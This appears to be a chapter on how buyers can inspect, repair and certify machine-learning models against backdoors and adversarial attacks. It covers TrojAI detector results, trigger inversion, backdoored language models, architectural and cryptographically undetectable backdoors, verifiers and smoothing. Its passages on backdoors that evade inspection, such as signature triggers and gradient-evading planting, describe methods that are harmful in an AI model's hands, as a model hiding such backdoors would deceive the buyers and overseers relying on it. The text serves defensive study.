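A plant-and-measure test requires control over training, which a buyer rarely has. Suppose the company buys its new intrusion detector instead of training one. The supplier delivers a file of weights and some code, and the detector scores well on the company's own traffic. A good score cannot rule out a backdoor, so the company can only inspect what it has received.

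The largest trial of such inspection was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its final results. The programme's testers trained 19,264 models, planted backdoors (which TrojAI calls trojans) in about half of them, and challenged research teams to build software that could identify the models with backdoors.

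### How TrojAI tested the detectors

TrojAI scored detectors on sequestered models, which the teams never saw. Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on those models in a virtual machine with no network access. This was more complicated than sending the models to the teams, but the aim was an automatic detector, and it prevented people from solving cases by hand.

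Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might have tuned their detectors to the hidden test models by trial and error. NIST kept a separate holdout set to check for this. In the image classification round of February 2021, some early submissions did very well on the published training models and poorly on the test models, which means they had memorised the training set. Scores were not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams don't seem to have exploited repeated submissions.

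For each model, a detector returned the probability of a backdoor. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the early target was 0.345. A single confident mistake can raise the average considerably, since giving a real backdoor a probability of 1 percent scores 4.6 on that model. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without improving detection.

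The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

This measure is less useful for a purchase than for a contest, because a buyer has one model rather than a set to rank and needs a threshold for rejecting it. Backdoors are also presumably much rarer in models on the market than in TrojAI's test sets. If 10 models in 1,000 had a backdoor, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean models would raise 108 alarms, 99 of them false.

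### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters, without running the model on any input. For example, if a trigger sends every input to the same class, the last layer has to map a much wider range of features to that class than to the others. In many common networks, positive weights then concentrate in that class's row of the layer's weight matrix. A tester can sum each row and check for an outlier.

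Most backdoors leave fainter signs, so the teams trained a second program to recognise them:

1. Collect reference models of the same kind as the suspect model, some clean and some with backdoors planted on purpose.
2. Summarise each layer of each reference model in a few numbers, such as its largest weight, its average weight and its singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
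3. Train an ordinary classifier to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones using these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the order of a network's weights but not its behaviour, so two models trained from different random starts cannot be compared weight by weight. Sorting the weights within each layer can help. For vision transformers trained from scratch on traffic signs, it raised one detector's AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For ResNet models in a TrojAI round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because those models started from the same pretrained weights, so their units already lined up and sorting only discarded information.

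Once trained, such a detector is fast: one team's took about ten minutes to check all the models in a malware round. Producing the reference models takes much more work, and nobody has a stock of them for a new architecture. A buyer of a small model could train some. On simple image networks with three or five layers, a detector using sorted weights scored above 0.95 after training on only 20 models. The company could train 20 small intrusion detectors, but it would have to guess what kinds of backdoor to plant in them.

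### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that forces one output. For an image classifier, it usually works like this:

1. Choose a possible target class t and a set of clean images from other classes.
2. Start with a random pattern p and a mask m, which sets where the pattern covers the image and how strongly.
3. Add the pattern to every image and measure how far the model is from answering t.
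4. Use the gradient to adjust p and m, so that the model moves towards t and the mask shrinks.
5. Repeat for every class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model is suspect.

In symbols, the search minimises the average over images x of

L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ|m|

where L is the loss when the correct answer is taken to be t, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The search resembles projected gradient descent, but a single pattern has to work on many inputs.

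The number of searches grows quickly with the number of classes because a backdoor may affect only one source class. A model with 100 classes has 9,900 pairs of source and target. The K-Arm tool searches mostly the classes whose patterns are shrinking fast, which cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with tools that search every class in full. For object detectors, which find and label several things in one image, existing tools took 50 hours per model on average, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a tool built for object detectors, finished in a few hundred seconds.

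Searching for triggers in text needs another adjustment, because a word cannot change by a small amount. PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words.

Successful trigger inversion gives the buyer a pattern that demonstrates the fault, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that there is one. Like any other failed attack, a failed search does little to prove that the model is safe. The method works less well on large or complex triggers. It also depends on gradients, so any operation in a new architecture that masks gradients can hide triggers, just as it can hide adversarial inputs. Attackers can also cause this problem deliberately. One TrojAI team developed GRASP, a way of planting working backdoors that gradient-based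 searches failed to find.

### Results by type of model

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in six rounds. The right-hand column follows their grouping, which also includes some closely related methods.

| Task of the inspected models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
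| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detection of malware's network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | Not given | 1.00 |

The network traffic round is the closest to the company's case, and both approaches did poorly on it. The round had only 48 test models, so if half had backdoors, sampling error alone could shift the scores by about 0.15 in either direction. Even so, the company has no reason to expect the near-perfect scores that detectors reached on Android malware models.

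Weight analysis was fast and accurate on many small models but weakened on large, complex architectures. When one team held the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection became less accurate as the models grew. A large model has spare capacity, so a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes. Larger models also produce more numbers to analyse, which calls for more reference models. Reese and colleagues warn that size was not the only thing that varied. They judge that trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach overall, especially in later rounds with larger models.

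Detectors generalized poorly to models they were not built for. NIST tested the detectors from three image classification rounds on the models from the other rounds. Many that did well on their own round did badly on the other two, although one team's detectors generalized better with each round. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from images to language. According to NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, a score describes a detector's performance only on the dataset tested, not its general quality.

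Accuracy also depended on the inspected model's architecture. In the September 2022 round, one team's detectors correctly classified 95 percent of ResNet-50 models, 77 percent of vision transformers and 67 percent of models built on MobileNet v2, a small convolutional network. Reese and colleagues conclude that newer architectures such as the vision transformer are harder to judge than traditional ones. Their figures only partly support this, because MobileNet v2 is older than the vision transformer and was the hardest for two of the three teams they list. Still, a detector's accuracy on familiar architectures is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new one.

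Backdoors with low success rates are harder to find with trigger inversion, which favours patterns that change the output on most inputs. A trigger that works one time in five can still be useful to an attacker, who would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which backdoors with low success rates still made jailbreaks of language models much more effective.

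### Large language models

The April 2024 round produced a perfect score on language models, but it tested an easy kind of backdoor on only 12 hidden models. The score is therefore compatible with the view of Reese and colleagues, who describe these models as an unsolved security problem and call traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible for them.

In that round, a fixed phrase triggered a fixed response. A tool called BAIT exploited this by searching for the response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a response to ordinary prompts, then lets the model continue. Training on a fixed response makes each token in it a strong predictor of the next, so the model assigns the planted text unusually high probability once it has the first token. BAIT also averaged 0.98 in a wider test of 125 models, but its designers had made most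 of those models themselves, again with fixed responses.

TrojAI's testers later planted a subtler behaviour, in which the model answers a question correctly and then shifts into an advertisement. The model words the advertisement differently each time, so such a search has no fixed text to find. The trigger may also vary, since other researchers have planted backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, rather than to particular words.

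Searching for triggers directly is hopeless without a shortcut. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, and triggers can also depend on meaning or on the course of a conversation. Still, the claim that detection is infeasible is a judgement about present methods, not a proof. BAIT worked because it used a shortcut for one class of backdoor, and other shortcuts may exist.

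### Natural trojans

A model can have a weakness that behaves like a backdoor although nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers a shortcut like this can use it much as they would a planted trigger.

Natural trojans cause false alarms because trigger inversion finds patterns that fool the model, whether or not someone planted them. A TrojAI team built a filter called Ex-Ray to tell natural trojans from planted ones. Suppose a search has found a pattern that makes a model mistake dogs for foxes. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of internal units that distinguishes the two animals, so that swapping a dog image's values at those units with a fox image's also swaps the model's answers. It then finds the units through which the pattern acts.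 If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern imitates real fox features and is probably natural; if not, someone probably planted it.

The filter improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by 2 to 41 percent. Its weakness is that attackers can use an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car, as a trigger, and a planted trigger that closely resembles the target class might pass as natural.

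TrojAI's testers tried to separate the two kinds by training their models to be accurate and to resist adversarial inputs, but false alarms remained a major problem. A buyer's model may not have been trained this way, so inspection could well raise more false alarms in practice than it did in the programme.

Buyers can avoid much of the confusion by asking separately whether somebody tampered with the model and whether an attacker could use the pattern. The first question matters for the contract and for trust in the supplier, and the second matters for deployment. If the pattern is a natural trojan, the supplier didn't sabotage the model, but an attacker could still exploit the pattern.

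### Removing a backdoor

Discarding an expensive model because it might contain a backdoor wastes money, so TrojAI later tested methods of repair. It scored them by fidelity, which is the share of the attack's success that a repair removes multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that it keeps. If a repair cuts attack success from 90 to 18 percent and accuracy from 80 to 76 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

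On image classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe scored at least 0.94. It learned from 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors, but a buyer of a new architecture would not have such a collection. Results on language models were much worse. In one snapshot of the leaderboard, the leading entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time. Another entry reduced the triggers' success rate to about 40 percent, but its repaired models scored 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, which is no better than guessing.

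Complete removal remains unsolved. A buyer also has no direct way to check a repair, since measuring the attack's success requires knowing the trigger.

### Backdoors in the architecture itself

Retraining from scratch on clean data removes any backdoor stored in the weights, but not one built into the architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a small fixed component to a standard image classifier. The component checks the raw image for a pattern. It contributes almost nothing unless the pattern is present, in which case it adds large values to a late layer and corrupts the classifier's output.

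They compared this with two backdoors stored in weights. An honest user took each model, reset all its weights and trained it on a different task, recognising faces. Both weight backdoors disappeared, but the architectural one still reduced the model to random guessing whenever the pattern was present. It lowered ordinary accuracy only modestly.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe the properties an architectural backdoor needs, which reviewers can look for. It must connect the raw input to a later part of the network, because once an image has passed through layers with unknown weights, later layers can't reliably recognise the trigger pattern. Ideally, it should work whatever the weights are. Their own attack only caused errors; to force a particular answer, a backdoor must also treat different outputs differently.

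TrojAI left architectural backdoors out. Reese and colleagues argue that buyers can find them fairly easily by inspection, because most models use well-known published designs and any departure would need a justification. (The survey Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, lists one TrojAI round as a test of structural backdoors, which conflicts with the programme's own account.)

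The argument is reasonable for a standard ResNet but fails for a new architecture, because reviewers have no familiar version to compare it with. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed an added sub-network. A new design makes the task harder. For example, a reviewer who had never seen Mamba, a state space model, would find a component that reads the current token and can erase the model's memory. This component is a normal part of the design but looks like a hidden switch, and the reviewer could mistake a real switch for another such gate.

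The source code is not the only way in. Childress and colleagues describe attacks through compilers and export tools, which add a hidden branch after the review of the source, and through automated architecture search, which produces designs too tangled for people to follow easily. A review of code and structure should therefore include the following checks:

- Trace every path from the raw input to later layers, and ask for a reason wherever a path skips the trained layers.
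- List the operations that have no trained weights but respond to particular values, such as fixed thresholds or unusual activation and pooling functions.
- Look for operations that mix inputs from different users. Some architectural backdoors leak or overwrite another user's output in the same batch.
- Compare the structure of the exported model with the source code, or rebuild the model from source with trusted tools.
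- Remove any component whose purpose is unclear, retrain and measure accuracy. If accuracy holds up, leave the component out.

There is little evidence of such attacks in the wild. A commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and reported 352,000 suspicious findings of all kinds, including some apparent architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues note that nobody has publicly shown that any of these apparent backdoors can be triggered.

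### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Better tools may not be enough, because inspection provably cannot detect some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, with two results that rest on different assumptions.

In the first construction, the inspector may send the model any inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside. The construction assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as software updates and online banking already do. The attacker adds a component that checks whether an input carries a valid signature and changes the answer if it does. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one, and the assumption rules that out. The construction works with any classifier. But Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe the signature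 check as an extra component in the model's definition, so a competent code review could find it.

In the second result, the inspector sees everything, including the weights. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and secretly draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden structure.
2. Anyone who could efficiently tell these numbers from honest ones could also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors.
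3. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method solves this problem. If they are right, no efficient inspection can detect the backdoor.

The most serious objection is that the second result covers only simple models with a random, untrained first layer, so it doesn't show that a transformer or a state space model could hide a backdoor equally well. The result still rules out any inspection method that works on every model, and anyone who claims a guarantee for a particular architecture would need an argument specific to that architecture.

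A second objection is that attackers don't need advanced cryptography when ordinary poisoning works. This is probably true of most attackers, but TrojAI's scores mainly measure success against backdoors planted by ordinary means. They are therefore little evidence that inspection would catch a supplier with the skill and motive to defeat it.

A buyer can also remove a backdoor without detecting it. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that this could be practical. However, the buyer has to treat every model, including the clean ones, and the treatment usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

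A practical weakness of the second construction is that the attacker must choose the random numbers. If the buyer chooses the seed and runs the training, the attacker loses that control.

### Inspection and provenance

Because inspection can condemn a model but cannot clear it, a buyer also needs to check provenance, meaning where the data, code and weights came from and who could have changed them. Each measure deals with different backdoors:

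| Where the backdoor entered | Inspect the finished weights | Retrain from scratch on trusted data | Review code and exported structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | May find it | Removes it | Does not find it |
| Altered weights | May find it | Removes it | Does not find it |
| Architecture | Unlikely to find it | Does not remove it | May find it |
| Compiler or export tool | Unlikely to find it | Does not remove it if the same tool is used again | May find it, but only in the exported model |

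In principle, retraining and code review together cover every row. Doing both is realistic for a small security model but not for a large language model, because almost no buyer can afford to retrain one, and Reese and colleagues consider it impossible to validate all of its training data. A buyer of a large language model has to combine partial measures, such as provenance records, inspection, input filters and monitoring in use.

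It is therefore better for the company to ask the supplier for the training code, review it, and train the detector on its own traffic with its own seed than to inspect a finished detector. It doesn't have to reproduce the supplier's weights exactly, since it will deploy the detector it trained. The main remaining risks are a flaw that the code review missed and poisoned data that intruders have put into the company's traffic. If the supplier will provide only finished weights and an inspection finds no backdoor, the company should document that result as it would any other failed attack, including the target outputs it searched.

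## What can be proved instead of tested

A proof can sometimes remove the doubt that a failed attack or inspection leaves, but only for a narrow question.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a trained model gives the same output for a particular input and every altered version of it within a stated limit. It therefore covers all attacks within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet, which passing a test cannot guarantee. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel to one photograph does not cover changes of 9/255 or any other photograph.

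A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. A detector that labels all traffic benign would have a certificate for every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Bound propagation by hand

A verifier is a program that searches for certificates. For each input it returns a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, no answer. Most verifiers use bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer and calculates a range that each number must stay within.

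Take a detector with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5. The attacker may shift each by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network has two hidden neurons with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with score s = a₁ − a₂ − 0.65

The detector raises an alarm if s is above zero. Without an attack, s is 0.35. The verifier has to show that s stays positive for every allowed input:

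1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so a₁ has the same range.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so a₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.05.

This bound is valid but inconclusive. It combines the lowest a₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest a₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6, and no single input produces both.

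Keeping track of how the neurons depend on the inputs gives a tighter bound. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its end points, so a₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this gives s ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05, so the alarm has a certificate.

The verifier can also split the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then s = 2x₂ − 0.65. Otherwise a₂ is zero and s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.65. The minimum is 0.15 in both cases, which is the exact answer. Splitting on n uncertain neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers for larger networks use branch and bound, which applies straight-line bounds first and splits only where necessary.

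### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, measures what these tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 sets in the main track, with 3,373 problems in all.

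The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of these problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits a problem into cases, found only 544 proofs, although it also ran on a weaker machine without a graphics processor. People designed the problems with verifiers in mind, so the 94 percent is not a success rate for networks in general.

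The malware classifiers had between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters, about the size of many real security models. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, had 138 million, but some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The two vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their designers had replaced the usual layer normalisation with a different kind, and the models classified only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly.

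Proofs are easiest for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues give results for several such convolutional networks, with up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image:

| Task and limit | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

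At 8/255, both accuracy figures are far below those of the best model on RobustBench, so an operator who insists on proof gives up a lot of accuracy.

Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. They usually don't know the true answer, so a false proof that no other tool refutes would go unnoticed. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so a certificate with a tiny margin may not hold on real hardware. Important certificates are worth checking with two different tools.

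### New operations need new bounding rules

A verifier needs a rule for every operation in the network that turns a range of inputs into a range containing every possible output. Simple rules for addition and multiplication cover much of any new design, but the bounds they give can be too wide to prove anything. Ladner and colleagues list no state space or mixture-of-experts models among the competition's networks.

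Selective state updates show why the simple rules fall short. One part of Mamba's hidden state can follow the rule

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ)cₜ

where aₜ is the share of the old state that survives and cₜ is the value towards which the current token pulls it. Suppose an attacker can move aₜ anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9, while cₜ and the starting state both lie between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the two, so it can never leave that range. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the two products separately, with aₜ = 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other, and gets a range from −1.1 to 1.1. The range widens at every step and approaches −2 to 2.

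Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, derived a better rule for this operation. They compare an original and an altered run that start from the same state. At every step, the step sizes of the two runs differ by at most a factor of e^ρ, and their values of cₜ differ by at most η. If the starting state and the altered run's cₜ stay between −M and M, the two states never differ by more than

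η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.21 for sequences of any length. The errors don't accumulate because a step that adds a large new error also erases much of the old one. The closest earlier bound grows with the length of the sequence unless the step size has a known minimum.

Humphries and Midgley then bounded whole Mamba blocks in two small models trained on one day of stock market data. These bounds hold for every possible input to a block, but they were between 300,000 and 3 million times larger than the changes that attacks could produce. For very small changes, a bound calculated around one particular input was at most 12.7 times the attack's effect. Certifying a single input requires this second kind of bound, so a usable verifier for Mamba seems possible. However, the result covers individual blocks, not a whole model.

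Expert routing is also difficult, because it switches abruptly. Suppose a router sends a token to expert A, which returns 0.2, if a score is above zero, and otherwise to expert B, which returns 5. If the score could fall on either side of zero, the output range has to include both values, however small the change to the input. A verifier can try to prove that the choice of experts never changes within the limit. Otherwise it has to bound each possible choice separately. A model that sends each token to four of 60 experts has 487,635 possible choices for one token in one layer, though the bounds on the scores may rule out most of them.

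One set of problems in the competition shows how people have dealt with such switches so far. It came from a database system in which one network chose which of several others to run. The team that prepared the problems found this switch "inconvenient/unsupported" for verifiers and trained a single larger network to replace it. Any certificate then applies to the larger network, not the original system.

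Writing a verifier for a new design may soon take less work. Developers using an AI coding assistant built Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, in two months, and it solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. But they used known methods on familiar operations, and a new operation may first need new mathematics.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no bounding rules, because it uses only a model's answers and ignores how the model computes them. It therefore works with any architecture:

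1. Add random noise to every number in the input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on many noisy copies and return the most frequent answer.
3. From a fresh set of copies, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the model gives this answer to a noisy copy.

If p is above one half, no change to the input shorter than the radius R can alter the most frequent answer. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) gives the formula as

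R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so R is about 1.16. The formula assumes that all the other copies went to a single rival class. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes that this gives a simpler but slightly looser bound than measuring the runner-up.

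The formula works because a small change to the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two classes. If that boundary is at distance R from the input, a share Φ(R/σ) of the copies falls on the correct side. Setting this share equal to p gives the formula.

The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over them, each value moves by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. The attacker could instead change a single value from its minimum to its maximum and stay within the same radius.

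The guarantee covers the whole procedure of adding noise and voting, not the original network, so the operator has to deploy that procedure. It also depends on random samples, so it holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Reaching p = 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence takes at least 688 runs of the model per input, even if all of them agree. With 100,000 unanimous runs, the radius at σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9.

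Certifying a larger radius needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) brought the method to full-size ImageNet photographs. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists the certified accuracy of the models from that work:

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
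|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

These figures are old, and the paper that lists them also reports much better results with adversarial training, but the trade-off between noise and accuracy remains.

### Certificates that attacks have broken

The amount of computation required still limits the method's use on language models. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied a text version to three mixture-of-experts models. This version hides a random 20 percent of the words instead of adding noise, and it certifies robustness to an attacker who replaces up to a certain number of words. Each certificate took hundreds of runs, so the paper tested only 100 texts per dataset.

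Standard attacks on sentences from film reviews broke 33 to 39 percent of the certificates that existing methods had issued, although the stated confidence was 90 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to routing, because changing a word can send tokens to different experts and so change which function the model computes. Their remedy adds a check that the most used experts stay within a fixed pool. This lowered the share of broken certificates to between 0 and 12 percent but roughly doubled the running time. Fewer inputs also received a certificate, and on one model the share of inputs certified fell from 94 to 38 percent.

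The main cause is probably the masking, not the routing. Smoothing works for any fixed rule that turns inputs into answers, and a mixture of experts is such a rule as long as other users' inputs don't affect it. But if the method masks only a fifth of the words, a replaced word remains visible in about four fifths of the copies. A guarantee that makes no assumptions about the model must allow for all of those copies changing their answer, which would reverse the vote. The methods still issue certificates because they estimate a constant that describes how the model behaves on such copies. *MaskPure* (2024), a related method, approximates this constant by the model's ordinary probability for the class.

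Another result in *CertMoE* suggests that routing is not why the certificates fail. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the pool from 20 to 40 percent of the experts on one model, attacks broke 45 percent of the certificates, compared with 33 percent without any routing check. A sound guarantee would hold for any pool size, and a larger pool would only change how many inputs receive one. They report no comparison with a dense model, which would have helped to determine whether routing is the cause.

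Hiding more words makes a real guarantee possible. If the method hides 90 percent of them, a single replaced word appears in only a tenth of the copies. *MaskPure* reports that RanMASK, one of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, is 91.1 percent accurate on news articles at this setting, down from 96.2 percent when it hides 40 percent. Before relying on any certificate, an operator should check whether its designers proved a limit for every constant in it or only estimated some of them.

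### Voting against poisoned data

Certificates can also cover poisoned training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. An attacker who inserts or deletes one training example affects only one part, and so changes at most one vote.

Suppose the company trains 100 small intrusion detectors in this way. For one connection, 71 vote for the class "port scan", 20 for "benign" and 9 for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from "port scan" to "benign", which narrows the gap by two. After 25 such changes the count is 46 to 45, so the result is still "port scan". A 26th change could reverse it.

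The certificate covers 25 altered examples only if each one affects a single part. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes assigning each example to a part by a hash, a number computed from the example's content and label. If an attacker edits an existing example, its hash changes, which may move it to another part. Each edit can then affect two votes, so the certificate covers only 12 edits. The company can keep the full 25 by assigning examples by an identifier that editing does not change.

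The certificate's limit is a number of examples, like the dose in a poisoning test. The certificate holds for any architecture if training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same model. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger would not work without the poisoned data.

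The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images for handwritten digits, but only nine for the harder photographs of CIFAR-10. An intruder could easily get more than nine records into a week of network traffic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several models on each example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible, but this depends on an unproven conjecture. Every decision also requires running all the models, which is practical for a small detector but not for a large language model.

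### Whether the certified limits match real attacks

Real attackers don't keep to the limits in a certificate. An intruder trying to avoid an alarm may add packets, wait an hour or use another protocol, and none of these is a small change in Euclidean distance. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They point out that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes and the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect too much.

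A certificate computed during use covers only further changes to the input the system received. If an attacker has already altered that input, the certificate may only guarantee that the wrong answer is stable.

Verifiers can work with limits that fit a task better. One set of problems in the 2026 competition used sentences, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers generated paraphrases and used a language model to convert them into lists of numbers. The verifiers had to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. This comes closer to what a user might type, but the proof doesn't cover paraphrases outside the box or the language model itself.

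*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that robustness to input changes within a simple distance limit is a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. A model that fails under tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who can make larger ones. The paper adds that certificates end the cycle in which each defence is broken by the next attack, which is true for changes within the limit.

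Certified accuracy is a valid minimum, so it gives an operator some help in choosing between designs. But it depends on the quality of the verifier's bounding rules as well as on the model. A Mamba detector could score near zero because nobody has found tight rules for it, while a convolutional detector that is easier to fool scores well. A low certified score is therefore weak evidence against a new architecture. Smoothing gives a fairer comparison because it applies the same formula to both designs, although it compares their noisy versions. If one design's certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attacks already tried within the same limit, the first is more robust within that limit, and no later attack can reverse the ranking.

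## Testing under the conditions of a security task

A model with high robust accuracy on photographs resists small changes to pixel values, but attackers in a security setting rarely make such changes. A malware author can add a megabyte to a program, but the program still has to run. An intruder can delay packets or send extra ones, as long as the intrusion still works. A person in front of a camera can change only the physical scene, for example by wearing a mask or altering the lighting. A security test has to give the attacker the same freedom and limits as the real task.

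### Attacks on real objects and attacks on features

Many detectors convert an object into numbers that describe it, called features, before classifying it. For an Android app, the features might be ones and zeros showing which permissions it requests and which web addresses it contains. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish attacks on these numbers from attacks on the object. They write the conversion as x = φ(z), where z is the object and x its features. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ. In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a series of edits T to the object itself that makes the model misclassify φ(T(z)).

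An attacker can set every pixel of a photograph independently, so changing the photograph is nearly the same as changing the numbers the model receives. The two differ a lot for software, because there is generally no way to run φ, the function that turns a program into a list of numbers, backwards to get a working program. Suppose an attacker wants an app to show the feature "calls a certain system function". The call needs valid parameters and supporting code, and adding those changes other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features, η. If x is the app's original list of numbers and δ is the intended change, the model receives x + δ + η, and η may help or hurt the attacker.

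They ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to state four constraints:

- Available transformations are the edits the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. No general method can decide this for programs, so the tester checks it with a set of automated tests.
- Plausibility means that the object looks normal to a person who inspects it.
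- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives ordinary cleaning steps, such as the removal of code that never runs.

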